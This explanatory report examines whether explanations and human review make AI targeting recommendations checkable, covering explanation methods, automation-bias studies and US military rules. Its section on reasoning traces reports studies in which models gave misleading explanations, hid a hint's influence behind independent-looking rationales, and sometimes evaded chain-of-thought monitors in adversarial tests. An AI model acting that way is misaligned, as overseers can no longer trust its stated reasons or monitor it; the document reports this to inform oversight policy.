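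A heat map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a score. Software can make one by covering each patch of the image in turn and measuring how far the score for "command post" falls. If covering the roof lowers the score sharply, the map highlights the roof. This can expose a crude mistake, such as a model whose score depends on the car park next door. But the map doesn't show what the model detected in a highlighted area. A highlighted roof could have military aerials or a clinic's radio mast on it. Covering one patch at a time can also miss important evidence. If either of two aerials is enough for the label, covering one leaves the score unchanged, so the map highlights neither.

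Feature weights suit systems whose inputs are named facts. Each fact gets a number showing how much it raised or lowered the score. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a simple model that imitates the complex one for inputs close to the case being decided (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026). SHAP calculates each fact's share of the score by averaging how much the score changes when that fact is added, across every possible order of adding the facts.

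Suppose a model scores a building 0.07 if it has neither aerials nor vehicles, 0.07 if it has only one of them, and 0.87 if it has both. Whichever is counted first adds nothing, and the second adds 0.80. Averaged over both orders, each adds 0.40, so the screen shows "aerials +0.40, vehicles +0.40". If the officer then hears that the vehicles have left, she may subtract 0.40 and conclude that the score is still 0.47, but the model would return 0.07. The weights correctly divide the credit between aerials and vehicles, but they don't show how the score would change if one of them were gone, which is what she needs to know.

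A counterfactual explanation names a change that would alter the output, such as "Without the vehicles, the label would be clinic." The officer may then be able to have someone check whether the vehicles are still there. But many such changes usually exist, and the software has to pick one. "Without the aerials" would be just as true here. The software may also pick a change that could not happen. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier technique for generating altered cases produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records.

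Another approach is to show the nearest examples, the labelled training images that the model treats as most similar to the new one. If every similar "command post" stands in a desert and the officer's town is in a jungle, an analyst has good reason to be suspicious. The display should also show how close each example is, because there will always be a nearest one, even if nothing in the training data resembles the building. The model may also have matched the images by shadow or camera angle, while a person comparing them assumes it matched them by their aerials.

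Links to source documents give the officer evidence about the building rather than an explanation of the model. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri et al., 2026) makes them a basic requirement in a design for the Brazilian armed forces. Each recommendation would carry a justification traceable to its sources, so the person deciding could validate or reject it. The design has no prototype yet. One proposed measure is the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence, but a system could score well even if the documents didn't support its conclusions. The software may also have found a document only after producing the output, and two links can lead back to the same satellite image.

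The officer's recommendation is also harder to explain because it comes from several programs run in sequence. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that users need to understand how a result came about as well as the result itself, and that explanation methods can only partly provide this understanding. Decision-support systems have many layers, and each layer and the way they combine need to be transparent. Even a perfect heat map for the detector would not show the officer why another program ranked this building above forty others.

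### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it persuades the reader, and still misdescribe the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

Suppose most of the command-post images used to train a detector came from one satellite, whose images have a slight blue tint, and the detector learned to respond to the tint. Another program writes the explanation: "Roof aerials and parked vehicles are consistent with a command post." The aerials and vehicles are there, and a sensible officer would find the explanation convincing. But the detector would have given the same label to a bakery in a blue-tinted image. A faithful explanation would have cited the blue tint, a reason so absurd that she would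 have known to ignore the label.

Researchers disagree about how to test whether an explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement* points out that the many existing tests are not equivalent, so a supplier who calls an explanation "faithful" has said little unless they also name the test.

Mayne and colleagues propose a practical test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave a language model a short description of, say, a heart patient, and collected its answer and its explanation. A second model then had to guess how the first would answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

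(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer guesses correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the scores ranged from 11% to about 37%. The models' own explanations also helped the observer more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests a model has some access to its own decision criteria that an outsider lacks.

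The same study found that 5 to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue and gave the explanation that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The smallest models produced highly misleading explanations most often, but so did Claude Opus 4.5 in 6.4% of cases, and it belongs to the same family as the model Maven has used.

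These were yes-or-no questions with tidy inputs, and the observers were other models instead of people, so the rates don't apply to targeting. Engineers can still use the test there. If a system gives the aerials as its reason for a label, they can feed it images of similar buildings without aerials and see whether the label changes. They have to do this before deployment, because the officer can't do it in nine minutes.

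### Reasoning traces

Many newer language models write a long text before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, reads like someone thinking aloud, which makes it an obvious candidate for level 2. In a memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 should require staff to preserve human-readable traces. They also suggest procurement standards that could oblige suppliers to provide traces that are "faithful and human-readable" and to declare any limits in interpretability.

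Anyone can see whether a trace is readable, but checking whether it is faithful requires an experiment. In a common one, the experimenter adds a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B", confirms that it changes the model's answer, and checks whether the trace mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 research in which reasoning models' traces disclosed reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time, though it adds that these models are still more faithful than models that do not reason at length. A staff officer at headquarters could easily supply such a hint by typing "we believe this is the command post, please assess", and the trace might then cite only the aerials.

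Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined whether a reader can tell which steps in a reasoning trace affected the answer. They took traces from small open models solving mathematics problems. From each step, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and measured the share of attempts that reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much adding it changes that share. In one geometry problem, a sentence in which the model proposed to check its setup for an error did not change the share. A later, very similar sentence about the position of one point raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

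The two sentences look equally important from the text alone. Du and colleagues had other language models judge which steps mattered, and the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the data would have allowed. Specially trained judges came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. An officer would face the same problem with less time, and these traces often ran to hundreds of steps. The study used small models working on mathematics, so it doesn't show how readable a large model's trace would be in a targeting task.

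Some evidence also favours traces. Mayne and colleagues reached the same positive conclusion when they gave observers the trace instead of the explanation written for users. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

However, a newer model can be harder to monitor than the one it replaces. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor was less able to infer facts about the model's behaviour from what it wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performed a task without being told to hide anything, and a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it.

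Astra's traces were harder to use mainly because they were shorter and left out evidence that the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed with longer traces but did not close everywhere. On one set of health questions, the test's intervention shifted Astra's answers, while the trace contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions mentioned the intervention more often than its predecessor's did. A model's trace is therefore not always more faithful than its final answer, although *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research suggesting that traces may be.

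OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors. It stresses that this happened largely in adversarial tests, where researchers told the model to do so, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the trace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

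For a defence ministry, this makes "faithful and human-readable" a difficult contract term. A supplier could make the traces readable by training the model to write tidy prose, without making them faithful. A replacement model's traces could also reveal less under the same contract. The proposal is more workable if the contract names the tests and requires the supplier to run them on military material for every new version. *Position* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which the tester changes the factors that a trace called decisive and checks whether the model behaves as the trace implies. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's other condition, that suppliers declare the limits of interpretability, may be more useful than the promise of faithfulness, because suppliers can already meet it honestly.

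### Is tested reliability enough?

If explanations are this unreliable, perhaps the officer should not depend on them. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that trust does not require transparency. We already trust other people without seeing into their minds. Wood thinks we could reasonably call an opaque targeting system capable, reliable and even, loosely speaking, ethical if it works as intended in every condition its testers can devise and holds back when a target is unclear or the expected civilian harm is high.

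Wood compares opaque AI to a military dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but a handler who has trained with it knows what it does well and senses when it is about to misbehave. Wood wants people who work with opaque AI to see themselves as handlers. They need familiarity with the system and some technical knowledge, and responsibility stays with the person who decides to "take off the leash". He doesn't reject explanation tools, but he points out that an explanation helps only someone who already has grounds to trust it. If a system gives no reasons, it is at least clear that the human has to judge, whereas wrong reasons may damage trust more than having none.

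The opposing view is that a lethal recommendation needs reasons that someone can examine. Braga and colleagues want the decision-maker to be able to reject a recommendation based on their own judgement and the rules of engagement, which is hard to do when the system gives only a label. Test results describe a whole class of cases, so even if a system is right 95 times in 100, the officer still has to decide whether it is wrong about this building. She can't work that out from the test results, but she might be able to from the patrol report.

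The dog analogy also depends on feedback. A handler whose dog sits down beside a suitcase finds out whether there was a bomb in it, and after a hundred suitcases has a sense of when the dog is wrong. The officer may never find out what was in the building, so she could use the software every night for a year and become more comfortable with it without getting better at spotting its mistakes. The handler also keeps working with the same dog, while software can change overnight without looking different to the officer. Engineers supporting Ukraine had algorithms retrained overnight. Wood and Rebera acknowledge part of this problem, noting that new versions can make a model obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed it.

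Defenders of tested reliability can answer that these are arguments for better testing. Forces can stage exercises in which the correct answers are known, test in snow and jungle as well as desert, and retest each version before it reaches an operator. Defenders can also object that software required to always give a reason will do so even when the reason is false, and that a false reason may persuade an officer who would have hesitated over a label alone.

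That reply works against explanations of the model, but much less well against evidence about the target. In Wood and Rebera's own example, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewing the video sees that the person has no weapon and stops the error. The reviewer needs the video and enough time to watch it, but can catch the mistake without ever learning why the software made it.

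The two sides disagree less on this point than their slogans suggest. An officer can responsibly use a detector that nobody can explain if she knows how often it errs in similar conditions and can look at the building it has flagged herself. If she can't look, because the image is eleven days old and the aircraft is about to leave, she has only the system's test record and its stated reasons. The test record describes other buildings, and the stated reasons may be untrue. The most useful item on her screen is then probably the list of what nobody has checked, since it gives her a specific reason to wait.

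## Do people check a recommendation better when it is explained?

A list of what nobody has checked helps only if the officer reads it and acts on it. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use machine advice, with mixed results. Explanations tend to improve checking when they make a mistake easy to see. Otherwise, people often agree with the machine more, including when it is wrong. Few of these experiments had military participants, and none of those below took place during real targeting.

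### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias can lead the officer into two errors. She can approve a strike on a clinic because the software labelled it "command post", or overlook the real command post because the software never marked it. In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed how easily people make the second error (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time. Students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time, although the instruments gave both groups the same information.

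Experienced people do better when a recommendation is wrong, but they still often make mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

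Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and give it more weight. It would affect the officer even if a colleague had suggested the label. Once she thinks the building is a command post, a van outside looks like a military van. Giving her more time may not help, because she may spend it collecting more evidence for the label. It would probably help more to ask her what she would expect to see if the building were a clinic.

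Loss of skill takes longer to appear. People who rarely do a task themselves get worse at it, and then they can no longer catch the machine's mistakes. The best recent evidence comes from a medical study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). It compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. This was not a controlled experiment, so another change at the same time may explain the drop. If image analysts respond in the same way, a headquarters that relies on human review would have weaker reviewers each year.

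Wood and colleagues also list action bias, a preference for acting over waiting, as a common worry about decision aids. An officer whose aircraft is about to leave could doubt the label and still approve the strike, and explaining the software to her would do little to prevent that.

### Tests of the agent transparency model

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the US Army's transparency levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants played an operator managing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered two plans and recommended one, which was not always the better one. The researchers varied whether the agent showed only the basic plan, added its reasoning, or also added its predictions and their uncertainty. With more information, participants were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting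 bad ones. They took no longer to respond and did not report a higher workload.

That is the most encouraging result for the officer's redesigned screen, but a similar experiment from the same period found that too much detail can reduce the benefit. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from their command. An agent suggested route changes and was right 66% of the time. Participants who saw its reasons performed better and followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none. But when the agent gave still more detail, including the time it had received its information, performance fell and automation bias rose again.

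The officer's screen did not show the age of the information. Busy people probably did not know what to do with a time stamp alone. For the officer, "image 11 days old: the building's use may have changed" may work better than "image 11 days old". Both experiments used simulated missions and agents much simpler than current software, so they don't establish how much a modern display should show.

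### When explanations make people agree

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong recommendations. They cite *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. The participants received advice, with or without an explanation, from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but it made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

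Explanations can improve an officer's overall accuracy while also leading her to approve more wrong strikes. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations to strike, 80 of them correct. Without explanations, an officer accepts 64 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 72 and 12. Her correct decisions, including the wrong recommendations she rejects, rise from 76 to 80, but strikes on the wrong building increase by half. A test that reports only accuracy would count this as a success, so a useful test has to report accepted wrong recommendations separately.

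Explanations can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, participants accepted fewer wrong answers. A path drawn through a maze, for example, is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

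A targeting explanation is rarely that easy to check. The officer may see aerials on a roof and not know whose they are, but she can check a patrol report by calling the patrol. These results therefore suggest that it is better to show evidence about the building than to describe the model, though nobody has established this with targeting staff.

### Studies with military tasks and participants

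In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Some received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" and others from a "human analyst", while a control group received none. The suggestion could be right or wrong, and the researchers described its source with high or low confidence. The wording was otherwise the same for the human and the AI, so any difference in responses came from participants' attitudes to the source.

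People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. How the adviser was described also mattered, which suggests that an officer's trust may depend partly on how her superiors or the supplier introduced the system. The study tested claims about the adviser's competence rather than explanations of its advice, and its participants were ordinary adults answering a survey.

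*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) extends the same question to future officers. It compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from the nine-country survey. The two groups are similar in age and education, which helps to separate the effect of military training from that of being young and educated. However, the study is a survey with a hypothetical task. The cadets had not spent months working with one system and were not under operational pressure, so the comparison is better evidence of the attitudes officers start with than of their habits on duty.

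Research on serving personnel also covers strategic-level decisions, such as whether to begin a campaign. Wood and colleagues point to work by Lushenko (2026) on how AI affects these decisions in the US military. Strategic-level decisions usually allow more time and involve more people than the officer's.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four serving Brazilian Air Force image analysts ten multiple-choice questions on electronic targets such as radars and command posts, and let them consult the manual. The analysts scored 8 out of 10 and took 26.5 minutes on average. A language model that searched the same manual also scored 8, in 7.1 minutes. The analysts then wrote a target report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7, which is a reason for an air force to give them help.

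The analysts never worked with the model, so the study measures its speed but not their reliance on it. An analyst who copied all of the model's answers would save 19 minutes and score 8 out of 10. To score higher, the analyst would have to recognise which two answers were wrong, and checking all ten against the manual could use up most of the time saved. Dantas and colleagues call their work a pilot and plan to compare manual with AI-assisted work next, which will matter more for accountability than comparing analysts with the model.

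### Making a judgement before seeing the machine's

If a recommendation shapes how people see the evidence, designers can hide it until people have looked at the evidence themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some saw its recommendation and explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait briefly, or ask to see the advice. These delays and extra steps made participants less likely to accept wrong advice than explanations alone did, but participants still accepted some of it. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most, so a headquarters that lets users choose their own display may get the one that protects least against wrong advice.

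*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes another experiment, which used a mission-planning task. Participants gave their own assessment, saw the assessment of an "AI Mission Computer", and then made the final decision. The researchers also varied how much background information participants had at the start. Those given more made better judgements both before and after seeing the recommendation, and were better at recognising when the computer was wrong. Because the benefit came from the background information, the study does not show that committing to an answer first is enough by itself. Participants also did not need military experience to take part.

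The officer could work in the same way. She would look at the images, the radio signals and the patrol report, and record what she thinks the building is before the screen displayed "command post". But she would still know that the software had picked this building out of thousands, which is a strong hint. To remove the hint, the system would have to mix in some buildings that it had not flagged.

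### How much time is there to check?

All of these methods take time, and published figures allow a rough estimate of how much time targeting staff have. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. According to Manson's figures, cited by GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

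If 10 of the 20 staff are on duty at any hour, they have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 staff-minutes a day. This leaves 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and 2.9 minutes at 5,000. If an analyst, a legal adviser and a commander must each look at every target, each has less than a minute per target at the higher rate. The Brazilian analysts spent an average of 2.65 minutes on a single multiple-choice question.

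This calculation is only an illustration, because the 20 people worked in one corps, while the target figures describe the capacity of a system with far more users. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven has over 50,000 users. With 200 people on duty instead of ten, even 5,000 targets a day would leave 58 minutes for each. The comparison with 2003 also exaggerates the loss of checking time if staff then spent 97% of their time assembling data, as Cukor said of the period before Maven.

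Processing a target does not mean attacking it, either. In the war with Iran, American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Central Command figures that Manson gave Hendrix. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. At that pace, ten people on duty would have 29 to 48 minutes per target, minus any time spent on targets they rejected. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the campaign eventually passed 13,000 targets.

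Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got five minutes. Fifty people working 40 hours a week for six months would have spent about 52 hours on each. Sankar's company sells the software, and he may be leaving out colleagues who checked the results. Still, he presents the figure as a success, and it would leave one person very little time to check anything.

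Manson told GZERO Media how such a pace affected one army artillery targeter. He was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and the account doesn't include how many suggestions were wrong. Accepting them quickly may have been sensible if nearly all were right, but neither he nor his commander could have known that from his clicks. Accounts of over-reliance before the strike on the school in Minab and of very short reviews in Gaza raise the same concern.

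The American military says that people make every final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. In the same statement, he praised AI for cutting processes that took hours or even days to seconds. Both claims can be true if the software saves time on assembling data, but a guarantee that someone decides does not specify how long that person has or what information they can see.

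Witnesses told Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control among the concerns. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance spoke about the "approval button", and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA spoke about compressed decisions. Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, addressed auditing and training.

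The testimony is expert opinion, but it fits the experiments, in which people who were free to reject wrong advice often accepted it. Counting how many wrong recommendations staff catch would settle the dispute. Measuring the share of all recommendations they reject would not be enough, because a low share could mean either excellent software or careless review.

### What could improve checking, and at what cost?

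An invented example helps show how much staff time each remedy takes. Twenty people, ten on each 12-hour shift, work without breaks and each spend ten minutes on a target. Together they can review 1,440 targets a day.

| Remedy | Example | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate delay | Nobody can approve a target in the first five minutes | Some decisions come up to five minutes later; no loss in the daily total if staff review other targets meanwhile |
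| Independent second review | Another person also spends ten minutes on each target | Daily total falls from 1,440 to 720 |
| Seeded errors | One recommendation in 20 is deliberately false | Real targets reviewed fall to 1,368 |
| Training | Everyone spends one shift in ten on training | Daily total falls to 1,296 |
| Limit per shift | Nobody reviews more than 40 targets | Daily total falls to 800, with 18 minutes for each |

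A delay helps only if people use it to check. Someone who simply waits five minutes for a button to unlock would not discover the clinic. A better rule might impose the delay only when specific information is missing, such as a recent image, and lift the delay once someone has obtained that information. Even then, waiting can be dangerous if the target is about to fire on friendly troops, so the case for delay is strongest for targets that will still be there the next day, such as buildings. Probasco and colleagues mention a rule attributed to General Colin Powell that commanders need at least 40% of the information to decide, but will often decide too late if they wait for more than 70%.

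A second reviewer may add little if they see the same screen and know that a colleague has already approved the target. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions.

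Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. If the second simply follows the first, they still catch 60% but take twice as much time. Independent reviewers also reject more correct recommendations between them. If each wrongly rejects 10% and either can stop a strike, together they reject 19%.

According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a bill introduced in the House in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This independent check could catch the detector's errors, but only if the rule also excludes human reports based on the same detection. The check could take minutes if a patrol is already nearby, or hours if a drone has to be sent.

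Seeded errors are false recommendations that supervisors insert to see whether staff catch them. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Seeding is probably needed when real errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Accurate software makes errors rare, so its users may become worse at spotting them.

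Seeding errors would also give the officer feedback that real strikes seldom provide, because a supervisor could tell her immediately whether she caught the error. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines how people assign blame for mistakes when results come late. Its participants took suggestions from a "Defense AI" and an "Offense AI" and had 30 seconds per decision.

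In the invented headquarters, planting one false recommendation in every 20 would make 72 a day. If staff caught 45 of them, the commander would know that the review was catching about 62% of errors of that type, which a count of approvals could not show. The false cases must resemble the software's real mistakes, and it must be impossible for one to reach an aircraft. Running them on a separate training copy would be safer, but staff who know they are using the training copy will probably check more carefully than usual.

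Training has some experimental support. In the study of crews, participants who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the automation failed to report. Probasco and colleagues want operators to pass an examination and gain practical experience before using a system for lethal decisions, and want commanders to recertify whole units as conditions change. The nine-country survey suggests that people who know a little about AI over-rely on it most. If so, a one-hour introduction could do more harm than good, although the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. Regular practice without the software is the obvious protection against loss of skill.

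Of the measures in the table, a limit on targets per shift has the least direct evidence behind it, and only the second review is more burdensome. Probasco and colleagues warn that faster tools put commanders under pressure to "do more with less", so a headquarters can easily spend the time it saves on more targets instead of better checks. The main advantage of a limit is that it prevents this, unless the commander raises it when the pace of the war increases. The limit should count every recommendation a person reviews, including the rejected ones. If it counted only approved strikes, someone could still click through a thousand recommendations in a night without exceeding it.

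## What do United States rules require?

Several United States rules affect the work of an officer who reviews AI recommendations. Some govern AI in general, some govern weapons, and others govern the people who prepare targets, whatever tools they use. No public rule appears to limit how many recommendations an officer may review in a shift, or to require that the officer's screen show how old an image is.

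Some of these rules are more binding than others. A statute binds the Defense Department until Congress changes it. The department's directives and instructions bind its staff, but its leaders can rewrite them. Commanders follow joint doctrine, such as the publication on the targeting cycle, unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require something else. Statements of principle are the weakest, because they are seldom specific enough to tell whether someone has violated them.

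### The 2020 ethical principles

In February 2020, the Department of Defense adopted five principles for its use of AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to combat and non-combat uses, so they cover decision-support systems. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. Its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent and auditable.

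The principle leaves open who the relevant staff are and how much understanding is appropriate. Giving an engineer full documentation could satisfy it, even if the officer sees only "87%". The principle is also more about how developers made the system than what the system did on a particular night. A list of the training images would count towards it, but an investigator could not use that list to find out which satellite image led to the label "command post".

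The principles probably still apply, though with less weight than before. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He also ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Liang infers from the order that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. But the department has not publicly repealed the five principles, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still requires weapons that use AI to follow them.

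The "any lawful use" policy removes limits that suppliers set by contract on otherwise lawful uses. Anthropic's contract forbade use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and when the company refused to drop those safeguards, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Neither safeguard concerned target recommendations, but if suppliers can no longer set conditions, the only limits left are the law and the department's own policy, and neither contains much about software that advises people.

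### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 has more force than the principles because it gives the military services and commands specific duties. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each weapon's interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

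"Appropriate" has never had a clear definition, as Liang points out. The interface clause is more concrete, but it concerns the state of the machine rather than the evidence about a target. If it applied to the officer's screen, a legible "87%", a green light showing that the model is running and a clearly marked off switch might satisfy it, even if the screen omitted the date of the image and the label "clinic".

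In any case, the directive does not cover her software. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, as long as the operator makes the selection. Maven performs much the same tasks, but the directive governs them only as functions of a weapon system. It applies when a missile's control unit suggests a target, but not when the same algorithm runs on a computer at headquarters and an officer passes the coordinates to an aircraft.

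Rosen and Anderson-Samways trace the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that these systems preserve human judgement because they only shape a decision that a person then makes. They reject that presumption. The boundary between shaping a decision and making it becomes harder to defend as Maven performs more of the steps between finding a target and striking it. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, a former senior defence official says that a platform for sharing information is fundamentally different from one for command and control. A platform on which a user can pick a target, choose a weapon and order the strike has features of both.

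An under secretary of defense said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating, and on 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it, among other measures. The rewrite need not add restrictions. According to Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, the president was directing the military to adopt AI faster. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. No revised directive appears to have become public by December 2026.

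### Rules written for intelligence analysts

Older rules for human analysts require much of what the officer's screen lacks. The Director of National Intelligence sets them for the intelligence agencies, including NGA, the imagery agency behind Maven's object detection. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, considering factors such as the age of the information. They must also explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and analyse alternatives. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources so that a reader can trace a statement to the original report.

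An analyst writing a formal assessment of the building would therefore have good reason to mention the eleven-day-old image, the assumption that nothing had changed since, and the possibility that the building was a clinic.

Directive 203 also standardises the words for probability. "Very likely" means 80 to 95%, "likely" means 55 to 80%, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. The 87% on the officer's screen is therefore "very likely", while the lower estimate of 40%, for sensors that may share a source of error, is "unlikely". The difference depends on a single unexamined assumption about the sensors.

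The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst might judge that the building is very likely a command post but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one old image and one radio intercept. Analysts may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. A detector's score combines the two in one number, or measures neither if nobody has calibrated it.

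These standards cover analytic products that intelligence agencies distribute. A box on a map or a computer-generated ranking probably does not count as one, particularly if it goes straight to the people running operations, as Project Maven's first leader wanted. If an analyst copies the box into a report, the standards apply to the report. As a result, the output that has been examined least can reach an officer with the fewest labels.

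### Which checks on a target are compulsory?

The targeting rules apply whether a person or a program first proposed the building as a target. Some checks are required, but each can miss the error in the officer's case.

| Check | Compulsory? | How it could miss the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | No, the commander chooses | Nobody asks for it |
| Validation against orders and the law | Yes | The reviewers rely on the label in the target folder |
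| No-strike list | Yes | The entry for the clinic is 60 metres from the building |
| Collateral damage estimate | Yes | Staff estimate the harm next door to a "command post" |

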